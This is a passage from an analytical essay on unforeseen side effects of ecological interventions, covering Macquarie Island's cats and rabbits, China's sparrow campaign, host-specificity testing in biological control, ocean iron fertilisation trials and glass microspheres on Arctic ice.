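The cats probably mattered, but it's hard to know how much. They disappeared at almost the same time as the supply of virus, so the new analysis covered very few years with effective virus and no cats. It also depended on the assumption that the virus had almost no effect from 2003 onwards. If the cats' effect on rabbits depended on how many seabirds were left, a matrix based on the island in 1970 would have been wrong by 2000, however carefully somebody had measured it.

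People foresaw the direction of the change. Both sides agree that the 1996 plan for removing the cats recognised that rabbits might increase. Dowding and colleagues add that the plan included rabbit control as a goal and budgeted for the virus. Bergstrom and colleagues reply that only one sentence of the plan mentioned the possible increase, and that its main concern was how controlling rabbits without controlling cats would affect seabirds. So the planners had identified the effect but underestimated its size, partly because they didn't know that their supply of virus would end.

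Dowding and colleagues point out that the AU$24 million was not simply an extra cost of removing the cats, because rabbits, rats and mice were always going to need control. The damage from the rabbits was not a reason to keep the cats either, since several species of petrel soon began to breed on the island or return to it. An operation that began in 2006 removed the rabbits, rats and mice, and managers declared it successful in 2014, as Springer reports in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (2016).

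Ecologists also modelled the likely side effects of that operation. A summary in ACAP's *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* reports that the model gave consistent results in some cases, despite great uncertainty about the interactions. The model showed that redpolls and starlings, two non-native birds, might increase and then affect the island's invertebrates and vegetation.

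### China's campaign against sparrows

Sparrows eat grain, but they also eat insects that eat grain. As in the example with the two prey species, how removing sparrows affects the grain supply depends on whether the direct or the indirect effect is stronger.

In 1958 the Chinese government began a campaign to eradicate sparrows, rats, flies and mosquitoes. People destroyed sparrows' nests, shot the birds and banged pots to keep them in the air until they died of exhaustion. The government eventually claimed that people had killed two billion sparrows. VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026) reports that researchers are very sceptical of that number because local officials had political reasons to exaggerate. But the birds had almost disappeared from the country within two years. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the Great Famine from 1959 to 1961.

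Frank, Wang and colleagues estimate how much the campaign contributed in *Campaigning for Extinction* (2025). They couldn't count the sparrows of 1957, so they scored how suitable each county was for sparrows, using modern bird sightings and data on climate, soil and elevation. They then compared harvests in more and less suitable counties before and after the campaign. Their harvest figures come from local histories that counties published in the 1990s, which are probably more reliable than the inflated official figures of the time.

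Before 1958, rice and wheat harvests showed no sign of falling in counties more suitable for sparrows relative to other counties. From 1958 to 1961, a county one standard deviation more suitable lost an additional 5.3 percent of its rice and 8.7 percent of its wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did not show the same decline. Frank and colleagues calculate that killing the sparrows accounts for 19.6 percent of the crop losses during the famine and about 1.95 million deaths, or 6.5 percent of the total.

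The crop results look fairly solid. They hold up when Frank and colleagues account for how suitable each county was for rice and wheat, and for other policies of the Great Leap Forward, the drive to collectivise farming and expand industry that began at the same time. But there are no good records of insect outbreaks, so Frank and colleagues infer the role of insects from the harvests and from what sparrows eat. Places that suit sparrows also tend to suit the other three pests, which makes it hard to separate the effects of killing each one statistically, although killing rats should have increased harvests.

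The estimate of deaths is less certain. The extra deaths were concentrated in 1960, and the result for 1958 to 1961 as a whole depends on the measure of suitability. The more suitable half of counties had about five more deaths per 1,000 people each year than the less suitable half, but when the analysis uses the full range of suitability scores, the estimated effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. To get a national total, Frank and colleagues also had to assume that the effect increases in proportion to suitability. The figure of 1.95 million is therefore rough, but the campaign plausibly contributed to a very large number of deaths.

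In this case scientists warned the government in advance. The biologist Zhu Xi told Mao that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and then had to import sparrows. Zhu didn't claim to know exactly how the harms and benefits would balance, and he asked for more research before anyone decided. Mao went ahead, and dropped sparrows from the list of pests only in 1960, after scientists had sent him detailed evidence on what the birds eat. A longer list of harms would have done little good, because Mao had already been told that killing sparrows could lead to outbreaks of pests.

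The warnings concerned pests and harvests, but government policy made the consequences much worse. The state took a quota of grain from each county, and in 1960 it took more from the counties that had lost the most sparrows, probably because officials expected their harvests to improve. Frank and colleagues think the loss of sparrows probably wouldn't have caused all these deaths without that policy. An ecologist with a perfect matrix for sparrows, insects and wheat would still have underestimated the death toll, because the matrix would have left out the grain quotas.

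## What does the record of biological control show?

In biological weed control, the list of side constraints is mostly the set of plants used in host-specificity tests. There have been more than 1,500 releases against weeds, enough for reviewers to count how often an agent attacked a non-target plant and whether anyone had tested that plant. The best-known disasters in biological control are weaker evidence about lists, because nobody had tested those animals against a list.

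### Toads, snails and mongooses

Live Science's *Everyone Agreed* reports that a published paper supported the 1935 release of cane toads in Queensland, scientists abroad reviewed it, and Australia's leading science body, the sugar industry and the prime minister backed it. Reg Mungomery, the government entomologist who brought the toads from Hawaii, had warned in print a year earlier that a false step in biological control could upset the whole biological balance. Yet PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia* reports no evidence that he or his colleagues checked whether the toads ate the beetles they were meant to control. The Director-General of Health banned further releases in December 1935, but sugar growers lobbied against the ban and the prime minister lifted it nine months later.

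Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown confirm in *A famous failure* that sugar production did not rise significantly afterwards. They suggest that the toads may have eaten some of the native predators of the beetles. According to The Conversation's *Everyone agreed*, the harm to wildlife was not surveyed until 1975, forty years after the release.

In the 1950s, agricultural authorities began releasing the rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail, to control giant African snails in Hawaii and elsewhere. It also ate native snails and drove some of Hawaii's to extinction, as Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* (2025) recounts. Biologists have attributed an estimated 134 land snail extinctions to it. They now think the rosy wolfsnail is actually several species, at least two of which were introduced widely, so the authorities didn't know exactly what they were releasing.

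An older case is the Indian mongoose, which people brought to Jamaica in 1872 to control rats in sugar cane. Van Lenteren and Bueno (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents*, report that it reduced the number of rats. It also damaged crops, ate amphibians, reptiles and ground-nesting birds, and became a reservoir of rabies.

Even a crude feeding test would have shown that wolfsnails and mongooses eat many kinds of prey. It would not have revealed that cane toads are poisonous, but it might still have prevented their release by showing that they would do little to control the beetles.

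### The thistle weevil and the cactus moth

Scientists tested *Rhinocyllus conicus*, a weevil that feeds in the seed heads of thistles, before releasing it in the United States in 1968 to control invasive thistles, but they mainly checked that it was safe for crops. They tested it on only one native thistle, and only to see whether the adults would feed, according to *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019). Surveys in Europe had already found the weevil on thistles in four genera, so its move onto native American thistles should have been expected. Researchers have since linked it to declines in two native species, including Pitcher's thistle, which is federally listed as threatened.

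The tests left out the native thistles because officials in the 1960s didn't value them much. They cared about crops and rangeland, and no rule required them to consider native plants. In *Successes We May Not Have Had* (2014), Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues point out that the main American laws on environmental policy and endangered species date from 1970 and 1973. They think the release would clearly break the law today.

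Releases of the cactus moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, went wrong for a different reason. Australia imported the moth from South America in the 1920s, and it controlled invasive prickly pears there very effectively. From 1957, people also released it on Caribbean islands to control native prickly pears they considered weeds. It later reached Florida, either on its own or on nursery plants from the Dominican Republic. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, judged that it might wipe out one rare Florida cactus without intervention, and that it would probably attack many of the roughly 87 native cactus species it could reach.

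In the Caribbean, the goal was to damage native cacti. A perfect list of the other plants on those islands would not have protected Florida, because no one was assessing Florida. The 2019 review by Hinz and colleagues notes that the governments involved acted legally, but argues that they should have expected the moth to spread.

### Counting the attacks

Suckling and Sforza assessed how serious such effects usually are. They counted 512 agents released against weeds up to May 2012 and found records that 43 of them had affected other plants. They rated 140 of these effects as minimal, minor, moderate, major or massive. Leaf damage is minor if the plant recovers. An effect is at least moderate if it reduces reproduction across a whole population.

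By this standard, 129 of the 140 effects were minimal or minor. Only four agents had reduced populations of non-target plants: the cactus moth, *Rhinocyllus conicus* and two other thistle weevils. The plants whose populations they reduced were all cacti or thistles.

Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer looked at fewer agents but found more attacks.

| | Suckling and Sforza | Hinz and colleagues (2019) |
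|---|---|---|
| Period covered | to May 2012 | to 2008 |
| Agents released | 512 | 457 |
| Agents recorded attacking other plants | 43 (8.4%) | 60 (13.1%) |
| Agents judged able to reduce other plants' populations | 4 (0.8%) | 3 (0.7%) |

Part of the difference comes from what each review counted as an attack. Hinz and colleagues included brief damage that Suckling and Sforza considered negligible, such as a beetle's feeding on sunflowers. They also used theses and unpublished reports, and asked individual researchers to fill gaps. But they left out agents that attacked only other invasive weeds related to the target, which Suckling and Sforza included.

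Totals also depend on whether we count agents or releases. The 60 agents are 13.1 percent of all agents, but the 122 releases that led to attacks are 8 percent of the 1,517 releases, because people released some agents in several countries or against several weeds. What counts as a separate release is also partly a convention. The world catalogue on iBiocontrol gives a repeat release of an agent in the same country its own entry if, for example, it came at least five years after the last one.

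Most attacks don't last. Hinz and colleagues classified 14 percent as collateral damage, which happens when an agent runs out of its weed and feeds on nearby plants for a few days or weeks. Another 44 percent were spillover onto the weed's relatives, which fades as the weed and the agent decline. About a third were sustained, meaning that the agent can live on the other plant without the weed. Sustained attacks are the most worrying, but the share of agents causing them fell from about 12 percent of those released before 1960 to 1 percent of those released from 1991 to 2008.

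### Were the tests wrong, or the lists too short?

Hinz and colleagues divided the attacks into 132 cases and found that 70, or about half, were predictable from what people knew before the release. In 58 of the other 62 cases, or 93.5 percent, nobody had tested the plant. In the remaining four, researchers had tested the plant and judged it safe before the agent attacked it.

The 93.5 percent is partly a product of the method. The review classed an attack on an untested plant as unpredicted, and it often assumed a plant was untested when the records were unclear. The figure of four is more informative. Researchers now often test dozens of plants for each agent, so they have probably cleared thousands over the years, with only four known mistakes.

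In each of the four cases, conditions in the field differed from those in the test:

- A leaf beetle fed on sunflowers when pollen from its normal host landed on them.
- A moth released against gorse came from a different population than the one researchers had tested, and its life cycle didn't match the weed's.
- A seed beetle attacked tree lucerne and a gall wasp attacked an Australian blackwood. Researchers had tested both insects only with their preferred host present. In the field, an insect may emerge when its preferred host has no suitable flowers or pods, and then it has to use something else.

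None of these attacks did significant harm to the plants involved.

Four may be slightly too low a count, however. Before Canada released another thistle weevil, *Larinus carlinae*, in 1990, researchers tested it on five native thistles and concluded that it was unlikely to attack native species. It now attacks several, including Pitcher's thistle. Hinz and colleagues don't count this among the four, because European records had already shown the weevil on several genera of thistles. They class it as a predictable attack whose extent people underestimated. Of the 70 cases, 21 are of this type, and 19 of those involve thistle weevils in North America. Somebody who relied on the tests alone would probably count at least a few of the 21 as false reassurances.

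Even if all 21 were errors of testing, omissions from the list would still be more than twice as common. When an attack surprised people, it was usually because the plant wasn't on the list, and only occasionally because a test gave the wrong answer. This suggests that careful testing can't make up for a poor list.

The record is also fairly encouraging about lists, because people got better at writing them. Attacks on untested plants fell from 54 percent of cases for agents released between 1961 and 1990 to 16 percent for those released between 1991 and 2008. The share of cases that people had predicted rose from 33 to 70 percent. The share of releases leading to any attack fell from 14.8 percent before 1960 to 5.3 percent after 1990. Stricter regulation may explain some of this, since officials also began refusing riskier agents.

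### How researchers choose the plants

Nobody can test an insect on every plant in a country. iBiocontrol's *Classical weed biocontrol* describes the usual solution, which A. J. Wapshere set out in 1974 and called centrifugal testing. Researchers start with the weed's closest relatives, in the same genus, then test others in its family and then more distant plants. They usually add important crops and rare native species.

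The rule works because most specialised plant-eating insects recognise their hosts by features such as chemistry, which related plants tend to share. If an insect ignores a weed's close relatives, it will probably ignore distant ones too. The 2019 review supports this, with 76 percent of attacks on plants in the weed's own family and 45 percent on plants in its genus. Of the 32 cases outside the family, 19 were short-lived collateral damage. The other 13 came from five insects with broad diets, released against the shrub lantana between 1902 and 1960 with little or no testing.

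A rule based on relatedness can put a plant on the list even if nobody on the project values it or has heard of it, which asking experts to name their worries cannot do. Applied to North American plants in the 1960s, the rule would have included the native thistles. But until about 1990, researchers often chose close relatives from the weed's home region, so they could follow the procedure and still miss the native plants most at risk.

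The rule also depends on knowing how plants are related. When researchers tested a stem-boring weevil for use against Dalmatian toadflax, they included only nine native North American plant species. Later genetic work suggested that a group of native American plants belongs in the toadflax genus, and further tests showed that the weevil could develop on one of them. Genetic studies have made this kind of mistake easier to avoid.

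Some hosts are easier to find by observing the insect in its native range. In 1995, Australia released a sap-sucking bug to control lantana, and it unexpectedly attacked fiddlewood, a popular ornamental tree. Researchers then surveyed the bug's native range in Mexico more thoroughly and found it on fiddlewood at low density. Hinz and colleagues think fiddlewood would most likely have been on the test list if anyone had known this earlier.

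A country can also reduce the risk by carefully choosing which weeds to target. In North America, where many weeds have close native relatives, 87 percent of the releases that led to attacks affected native plants. In Australia, which has a more distinctive flora, the figure was 48 percent. But avoiding every weed with native relatives would exclude some of the worst weeds, many of which other methods don't control well.

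Agents that became very common attacked non-target plants about as often as agents that stayed scarce. Apart from brief collateral damage, a list of constraints that works for a small population of insects therefore seems to keep working for a large one. This may not be true of other kinds of intervention. It isn't true of effects that pass through a food web, since the gall flies that fed Montana's deer mice mattered only because there were so many of them.

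### From the cage to the field

Researchers test an insect on a plant in two main ways. In a no-choice test, they shut the insect in with that plant alone, which shows what it can live on if it has to. In a choice test, they also offer the target weed or other plants, which shows what it prefers. Field experiments come closer still to real conditions, because the insect also has to find the plant.

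Caged insects often accept plants that they would ignore outside. If regulators reject every agent that feeds on a plant other than its target in a no-choice test, they will reject many safe ones. But if they ignore such results, they may let through an insect like the tree lucerne beetle, which researchers had tested only in choice tests.

Researchers in New Zealand have tried to put a number on the risk, as Landcare Research's *A prototype tool for calculating relative performance risk scores* explains. They compare how well an insect does on a test plant with how well it does on the weed:

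risk score = (survival on test plant ÷ survival on weed) × (eggs on test plant ÷ eggs on weed).

Suppose 40 percent of larvae survive on a native plant and 80 percent on the weed, and females lay 30 eggs on the native plant for every 50 on the weed. The score is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

The researchers calculated scores for 23 agents that New Zealand had already released, then checked which of the test plants the insects used in the field. The scores correlated strongly with field use, and no plant with a score below 0.33 was a field host. The scores are useful because they measure how well an insect can live on a plant, rather than only whether it will feed there. But the researchers derived the threshold from the same 23 agents, so it might not hold for insects released elsewhere. Landcare Research calls the tool a prototype and says that a larger international dataset is coming.

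### Why insect pests are harder

About 80 percent of the world's introductions of invertebrate agents have targeted insect pests and about 18 percent have targeted weeds, according to Hajek, Hurley and colleagues in *Exotic biological control agents* (2016). Most agents used against insects are predators or parasitoids (insects whose young develop in or on another insect and kill it), and their record is harder to interpret than that of agents used against weeds.

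Host-range testing began later for insects that eat other insects than for those that eat plants. Officials worried early on that a plant-eating insect might damage crops, but an insect that ate other insects seemed useful almost by definition. Many practitioners thought a broad diet was an advantage, because the agent could survive on other prey when the pest was scarce. In Australia, researchers started testing insect-eating agents only in the 1980s.

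Attacks on non-target species are fairly common. Hajek and colleagues cite one study in which 16 percent of 313 parasitoids introduced to North America sometimes used non-target hosts, and another in which 22 percent of 243 agents in Hawaii had attacked other species. Measured harm is much rarer. A world review found evidence of it for only eight of the more than 2,000 agents introduced against insects and other arthropods.

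One of the eight is *Compsilura concinnata*, a parasitic fly that Americans introduced at the start of the twentieth century to control the gypsy moth. It is known to attack at least 200 species of native moths and butterflies, and it has reduced the numbers of some. The fly *Bessa remota* supposedly exterminated two moths in Fiji, the coconut pest it was meant to control and a native relative, but a more recent assessment argues that nobody can be sure without a proper survey.

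Relatedness is a poorer guide to which species a parasitoid will attack than to which plants a plant-eating insect will eat. Many parasitoids search a particular habitat or part of a plant and attack suitable insects there, whether or not those insects are closely related. Researchers therefore also try to test species that live in the same places as the pest at the same time of year. This criterion is much vaguer than the one used for insects that control weeds, where testing starts with the weed's genus and works outwards.

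In many cases, feeding tests also measure the wrong kind of harm. Hajek and colleagues list 12 agents with documented or suspected effects on whole populations of other species, and competition is probably at least part of the cause for nine of them. The harlequin ladybird, introduced to eat aphids, has reduced native ladybirds by competing with them for food and by eating them. Testing which aphids it eats would not reveal either effect.

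Better information from an agent's home range can help. Kaufman and Wright (2017), in *Assessing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Approaches for Insect Biological Control Introductions*, asked whether people could have predicted attacks by three foreign parasitoids on a native Hawaiian moth using only records from outside Hawaii. A parasitoid has to live in the same habitat as the moth, be active at the same time, and then attack it. They estimated a probability for each of these steps and compared the predictions with parasitism in the field.

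The method gave reasonable predictions when there were comprehensive data from the place of origin, and poor ones when data were scarce. Published records of the parasitoids came only from farms and grassland, so one scenario assumed that they would never meet a forest moth, while the worst-case scenario assumed that they certainly would. With so little information, the result can be almost anything, depending on how the assessor interprets a missing record.

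### What caution costs

Biological control has also had benefits. In *A benefit–risk analysis for biological control introductions*, Heimpel, Abram and colleagues credit it with sustained control of more than 250 invasive pests and weeds, and say that a minority of releases caused environmental harm. In Hawaii, a gall wasp that arrived in 2005 threatened the native wiliwili tree so severely that people began storing its seeds in case it went extinct. Researchers released one of the wasp's natural enemies in 2008, and the tree survived.

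Approval has become slow and expensive. Undark reports that testing and permits in the United States take three to 15 years and cost $1 million to $2 million per agent. The number of new agents released against weeds and insects has fallen sharply around the world.

Hinz and colleagues (2014) describe five successful American agents that they believe regulators would refuse today. The oldest, a leaf beetle released in 1945 against St Johnswort, cleared more than 99 percent of an infestation that had covered over 800,000 hectares of California. But it can complete its life cycle on several related plants, including native ones. In the field it attacked one native species, which has remained common.

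The newest of the five is a beetle released in Florida against tropical soda apple, an invasive nightshade. In choice tests it laid an average of 68 eggs on the weed and 0.2 on eggplant, and a few larvae matured on eggplant in the laboratory. Researchers then surveyed 30 unsprayed eggplant fields in South America and found none of the beetles. Nobody has reported damage to Florida's eggplants since the release. Yet American reviewers later advised against releasing a related beetle that laid even fewer eggs on eggplant and whose larvae couldn't develop on it.

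According to the 2014 analysis, American regulators treat possible harm to a crop or an endangered plant as a strict side constraint, with no mandate to weigh it against the benefits of controlling the weed. They also tend to apply the constraint to how an insect behaves in a cage, which only roughly predicts how it will behave outside.

A ban on harming a native species can leave that species worse off. In 1999 a flea beetle released against leafy spurge had damaged 87 percent of the plants in a population of a native spurge that grew among the weed. By 2002 the weed had declined from more than half of the ground cover to less than 6 percent, and the native population had grown from 31 plants to 542. A ban on any damage to the native spurge would have prevented the beetle damage but left the plants competing with the weed.

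The five cases can't show how often a strict regulator blocks a good agent rather than a bad one, because Hinz and colleagues chose agents that had succeeded and seemed safe. Caution also explains part of the clean record of two of the five. California refused to allow a mite that attacks field bindweed, and nearly all the native plants on which the mite can develop grow only in that state. The toadflax weevil had also not reached most of the native plants at risk when Hinz and colleagues wrote.

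The evidence for benefits has gaps as well. *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?*, a review by researchers at the Chicago Botanic Garden, covered more than 425 papers on weed control. Fewer than 3 percent both had a design that could detect a decline in the weed and found a measurable effect of the insect. The other agents may still have worked, since a badly designed study can miss a success. But these gaps make it harder to compare risks and benefits carefully than advocates sometimes suggest.

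### What thin monitoring could have missed

All these counts include only recorded harms. Systematic surveys after a release are rare, and many of the known attacks were discovered by chance. New Zealand probably has the most thorough surveys. By 2008 it had released 50 agents against weeds, and eight of them (16 percent) had attacked other plants. But researchers had systematically surveyed only 33 of the 50, and eight out of 33 is 24 percent. If the world's records fall short by the same proportion, the 13 percent in the 2019 review should be closer to 20 percent. This is only a rough guess, and most countries have looked less carefully than New Zealand.

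Undark cites a finding by Hinz and others that about 5 percent of weed agents released between 2009 and 2016 have attacked the wrong species, compared with nearly 20 percent of those released before 1960. The improvement is probably real, but the newer agents have had much less time to attack other species, which is why the 2019 review left out releases after 2008.

A large denominator can also make a record look better than it is. Van Lenteren and Bueno examined 1,099 natural enemies that people had studied or used in Latin America and the Caribbean. Apart from the toad and the mongoose, they found recorded harm from only one introduced species, the harlequin ladybird. Most of the 1,099 are native species, though. Only about 200 of the foreign insects and other invertebrates are known to have established, and a species that dies out soon after release has little chance to do harm. They also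 relied on secondary sources. They say that until about 50 years ago people usually didn't monitor releases for side effects, and they expect that many minor effects went unnoticed.

Some totals are low because they count only serious harm. *Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses* (Gutierrez, Ponti and colleagues, 2025) repeats an estimate of ten negative outcomes from more than 2,000 agents released against pests and weeds. The weed reviews alone found dozens of agents that had attacked other plants. Both counts can be right because most of those attacks did little damage. Neither is much evidence about indirect effects, which Hinz and colleagues left out of their review. Suckling and Sforza tried to assess these effects separately and found mostly weak evidence.

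Defenders of the record reply that people would have noticed a serious decline in a native plant, at least in the countries that use biological control most. This is fairly convincing for weed control, because botanists monitor rare plants, and New Zealand's surveys found some unexpected attacks but no major harm to crops or native species. It is much less convincing for insect control, because few people count native parasitoids or moths, and often nobody counted them before the release either. The true share of weed agents that attack other plants could easily be one and a half times the published figure. It would be more surprising if the share doing serious direct harm were many times higher than 1 percent.

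An agent can also become less safe after it has passed its tests. Kayri Havens of the Chicago Botanic Garden told Undark that a starving insect may evolve to eat a slightly different plant. Other researchers replied that small shifts to close relatives are possible, but they know of no agent that has evolved to eat something entirely new. A warmer climate could make an agent less safe without any evolution, by changing where the insect lives and which plants it meets. *Weed biocontrol with introduced insects under climate change* discusses harm to other species through changed habitats. Either change could take decades to appear. George Heimpel, a biological control researcher at the University of Minnesota, says that funding is much easier to get while a species is still a pest, so money for monitoring tends to run out when an agent succeeds.

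## What did ocean and sea-ice experiments find that their designers had not planned for?

A patch of fertilised seawater mixes into the rest of the ocean within weeks, so researchers can't go back later to look for damage, as they can for decades after an insect establishes in a new country. They have only the measurements they took at the time and the samples they brought home. One of the most worrying effects of iron fertilisation was found in samples that were up to 15 years old.

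### How iron could store carbon

Large parts of the ocean have plenty of nitrate and phosphate but few plankton, because the water contains too little iron. In 1990 the oceanographer John Martin suggested that dust had supplied the missing iron during the last ice age, and that the extra plankton had helped lower atmospheric carbon dioxide. The idea attracted interest partly because it looked cheap. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ocean iron fertilization experiments* that plankton need only about one atom of iron for every 100,000 atoms of carbon. A tonne of iron could therefore, in theory, support more than 20,000 tonnes of carbon.

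But when animals or bacteria consume the plankton near the surface, most of the carbon turns back into carbon dioxide and can return to the air. To stay out of the atmosphere for about 1,000 years, the carbon has to sink below the layer that winter storms mix.

Scientists first added iron to bottles of seawater, and the plankton grew. Critics pointed out that the bottles left out the larger animals that would normally eat the plankton. The first open-sea trial, IronEx-1, took place in the equatorial Pacific in October 1993, and the response was weaker than expected. Perhaps another nutrient had run short, the iron had sunk, the patch had slid under other water and lost its light, or animals had eaten the plankton. A longer trial in the same area followed in 1995 to find out why.

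Yoon and colleagues count 13 iron trials. Iron clearly increased plankton growth, but only one trial, EIFEX in 2004, detected a significant increase in the carbon sinking below the winter mixed layer. Smetacek, Arrieta and colleagues (2012) ran EIFEX inside an eddy, a rotating body of water that held the fertilized patch together. They also stayed for 39 days, compared with an average of about 22 for the earlier trials, to see what happened when the bloom died. Many of the other trials ended too early to show whether more carbon would sink that deep.

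### LOHAFEX

LOHAFEX, an Indian and German trial in the Atlantic part of the Southern Ocean, also lasted 39 days and used an eddy. Martin, Rutgers van der Loeff and colleagues (2013) report the results in *Iron fertilization enhanced net community production but not downward particle flux*. Starting on 27 January 2009, the ship spread two tonnes of iron over 300 square kilometres, and added another two tonnes 18 days later. Chlorophyll and plankton growth roughly doubled.

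Most of the plankton that grew were the wrong kind for storing carbon. Diatoms, which build silica shells and often sink in large numbers when a bloom ends, made up less than 10 percent of the plant plankton by mass because the water had too little dissolved silicon for them. Nearly all the rest were flagellates less than a hundredth of a millimetre across. According to Schulz, Montresor and colleagues (2018), in *Remarkable structural resistance of a nanoflagellate-dominated plankton community to iron fertilization*, little carbon sank either inside or outside the patch, even though plankton were abundant.

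Small crustaceans called copepods ate a large part of the bloom. Estimates based on the droppings of one species suggest that it alone usually ate over 30 percent of the new growth, although individual estimates range from 0.7 to 240 percent. Discover reported that amphipods, which are larger crustaceans, then ate the copepods. Sinking copepod droppings made up about 45 percent of the carbon that reached the deep traps. But the patch also had about 100,000 copepods of another genus, *Oithona*, under each square metre, and these eat droppings.

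Martin and colleagues detected no increase in the amount of carbon sinking from the fertilised patch. The community there produced about 250 milligrams of carbon per square metre per day beyond what it used itself. Up to 160 milligrams of that stayed in the surface layer. About 75 sank past 100 metres, similar to the amount in unfertilised water nearby, and traps at 200 and 450 metres mostly caught less than 14. Over 30 days and 300 square kilometres, the net production comes to roughly 2,300 tonnes of carbon, while the four tonnes of iron added could in theory have supported over 80,000.

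This doesn't show that fertilisation can never work there. Martin and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of few diatoms from that of many grazing copepods, and some carbon might have sunk after the ship left, although they doubt it was much. The traps also drifted, so they may not always have stayed below the patch.

LOHAFEX illustrates a problem with forecasting rather than an unlisted harm, because the scientists set out to learn whether carbon would sink and got an answer. Iron had the expected effect on growth, but what happened next depended on which plankton and animals were in the water, and nobody could have learned that from a bottle experiment.

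### A toxin in stored samples

*Pseudo-nitzschia* is a genus of diatoms that blooms along many coasts. Most coastal species make domoic acid, a nerve poison that accumulates in shellfish and small fish and can kill the seabirds and sea lions that eat them. Scientists had known this for years, but they considered the open-ocean species harmless.

Trick (2010) found that once iron was available at Ocean Station Papa, a long-studied site in the north-east Pacific, the sparse *Pseudo-nitzschia* there produced about 200 picograms of the toxin domoic acid per litre. The toxin also shifted the mix of plankton in favour of *Pseudo-nitzschia*, so the bloom could help to make itself more toxic.

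Mary Silver of the University of California, Santa Cruz, had meanwhile noticed the same diatoms during a 2007 cruise in the Gulf of Alaska, and samples from the cruise tested positive for the toxin. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Iron stimulates blooms of toxin-producing algae in open ocean, study finds*, she then worked with Kenneth Coale, who still had samples from iron trials he had helped lead in 1995 and 2002. "We thought the toxin would have broken down, but it was still there," she said.

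*Toxic diatoms and domoic acid in natural and iron enriched waters* (Silver, Bargu and colleagues, 2010) reports domoic acid concentrations of up to 220 nanograms per litre in the 2002 samples from the Southern Ocean, about a thousand times the level at Station Papa. Similar concentrations have accompanied animal deaths in coastal waters. Silver and colleagues also found *Pseudo-nitzschia* at 34 of 35 sampling stations across the Pacific, and measurable toxin at 14 of the 26 stations they tested for it.

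The toxin therefore occurs naturally, and Silver thinks that dust storms and volcanic eruptions have been setting off such blooms for millions of years. No poisoned animals were reported during the trials, but nobody was looking for them. The concern is that a fertilisation programme would try to produce blooms year after year, while natural blooms are occasional.

Domoic acid was unlisted in 1995 and 2002 if an effect counts as listed only when somebody could have checked it. People could have imagined this harm, since they knew that close relatives of these diatoms were poisonous, and they had an assay for the poison. They left domoic acid out because of a barely tested belief about oceanic species.

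This harm is also hard to separate from the goal, because diatoms are the plankton most likely to carry carbon into the deep ocean, and *Pseudo-nitzschia* is a diatom that responds strongly to iron. In the western subarctic Pacific, Silver and colleagues found that sinking cells probably carried significant amounts of toxin down to between 150 and 500 metres. Not every diatom bloom is toxic, but choosing sites where diatoms do well makes a toxic bloom more likely.

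### Nutrients that would have fed other waters

Southern Ocean plankton leave some nitrate and phosphate unused. Currents carry part of this north beneath the surface, and it eventually feeds plankton in warmer seas. If a fertilised bloom takes up these nutrients and sinks, less reaches those seas, an effect called nutrient robbing.

During LOHAFEX, nitrate in the patch fell from 20 to 17.5 micromoles per litre. Little of the bloom sank, so much of that nitrogen probably returned to the water. A more successful trial, in which more of the bloom sank, would have removed more nitrogen. Plankton contain very roughly 16 atoms of nitrogen for every 106 of carbon, so sinking a billion tonnes of carbon would also carry down about 180 million tonnes of nitrogen, more than the world's farmers spread as synthetic fertiliser in a year.

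A ship that follows a patch for 40 days cannot observe this effect, which would appear thousands of kilometres away and years later, so the estimates come from models. In 2023 Alessandro Tagliabue and colleagues simulated large-scale iron fertilisation in a world with high emissions. Within about 20 years it worsened the decline in tropical marine animals that climate change was already causing, and it removed little carbon dioxide from the air. Models of ocean life are crude, so the size of the loss could easily be wrong. The direction is easier to believe, because nutrients used up in the fertilised water are no longer available to life elsewhere.

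Buesseler, Bianchi and Yoon (2026), in *The case for ocean iron fertilization field trials*, acknowledge that the earlier trials were too short and too small to evaluate wider ecological responses. They want the next trials to cover about 1,000 square kilometres and last more than three to six months. They would also agree in advance on points at which to stop or continue, and use models to estimate regional and global effects. This seems sensible, but even a trial of this size couldn't test a forecast about tropical fisheries.

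In 2012 a company set up by a Haida village put roughly 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the sea off Haida Gwaii, in western Canada, mainly hoping to feed salmon. Yoon and colleagues call the release illegal because governments had already restricted ocean fertilisation under the London Convention and Protocol. It is still unclear whether the salmon benefited. Yoon and colleagues also worry that research institutions have become too afraid of bad publicity to run trials, which may leave ocean fertilisation to people who measure less.

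### Glass microspheres on Arctic ice

The Arctic Ice Project, a Californian nonprofit, wanted to slow the loss of sea ice by covering parts of it with a thin layer of hollow glass microspheres, tiny bubbles that manufacturers already use as a filler in paints and plastics. Young sea ice is thin and dark, so a white powder might help it reflect more sunlight and survive the summer.

Early tests were encouraging but small. Microspheres on a frozen pond in Minnesota raised its albedo (the fraction of sunlight it reflects) from 0.17 to 0.36 and reduced melting by a third, according to Ocean Visions, a nonprofit that assesses ocean-based climate proposals. The largest test covered about 4,200 square metres. A 2018 paper from the project recommended treating 25,000 square kilometres, about six million times that area.

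In 2022 the polar scientists Melinda Webster and Stephen Warren calculated that the microspheres might melt the ice faster. AGU's *Glass microspheres aren't the answer for saving Arctic sea ice* (2022) explains how. The project's own 2018 measurements implied that a layer would reflect 43 percent of sunlight, let 47 percent through and absorb the other 10 percent as heat. Whether this brightens a surface depends on how bright it was to begin with. If the layer reflects a fraction r of the light and lets through a fraction t, and the surface beneath has albedo α, the combined albedo is approximately

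r + t²α / (1 − rα).

The first term is the light that reflects directly off the glass. The second is the light that passes through the glass, reflects off the ice and gets out again, including light that bounces back and forth several times first.

| Surface | Albedo without glass | With glass that absorbs 10% | With glass that absorbs 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota pond ice | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
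| Moderately bright ice | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Snow-covered sea ice | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

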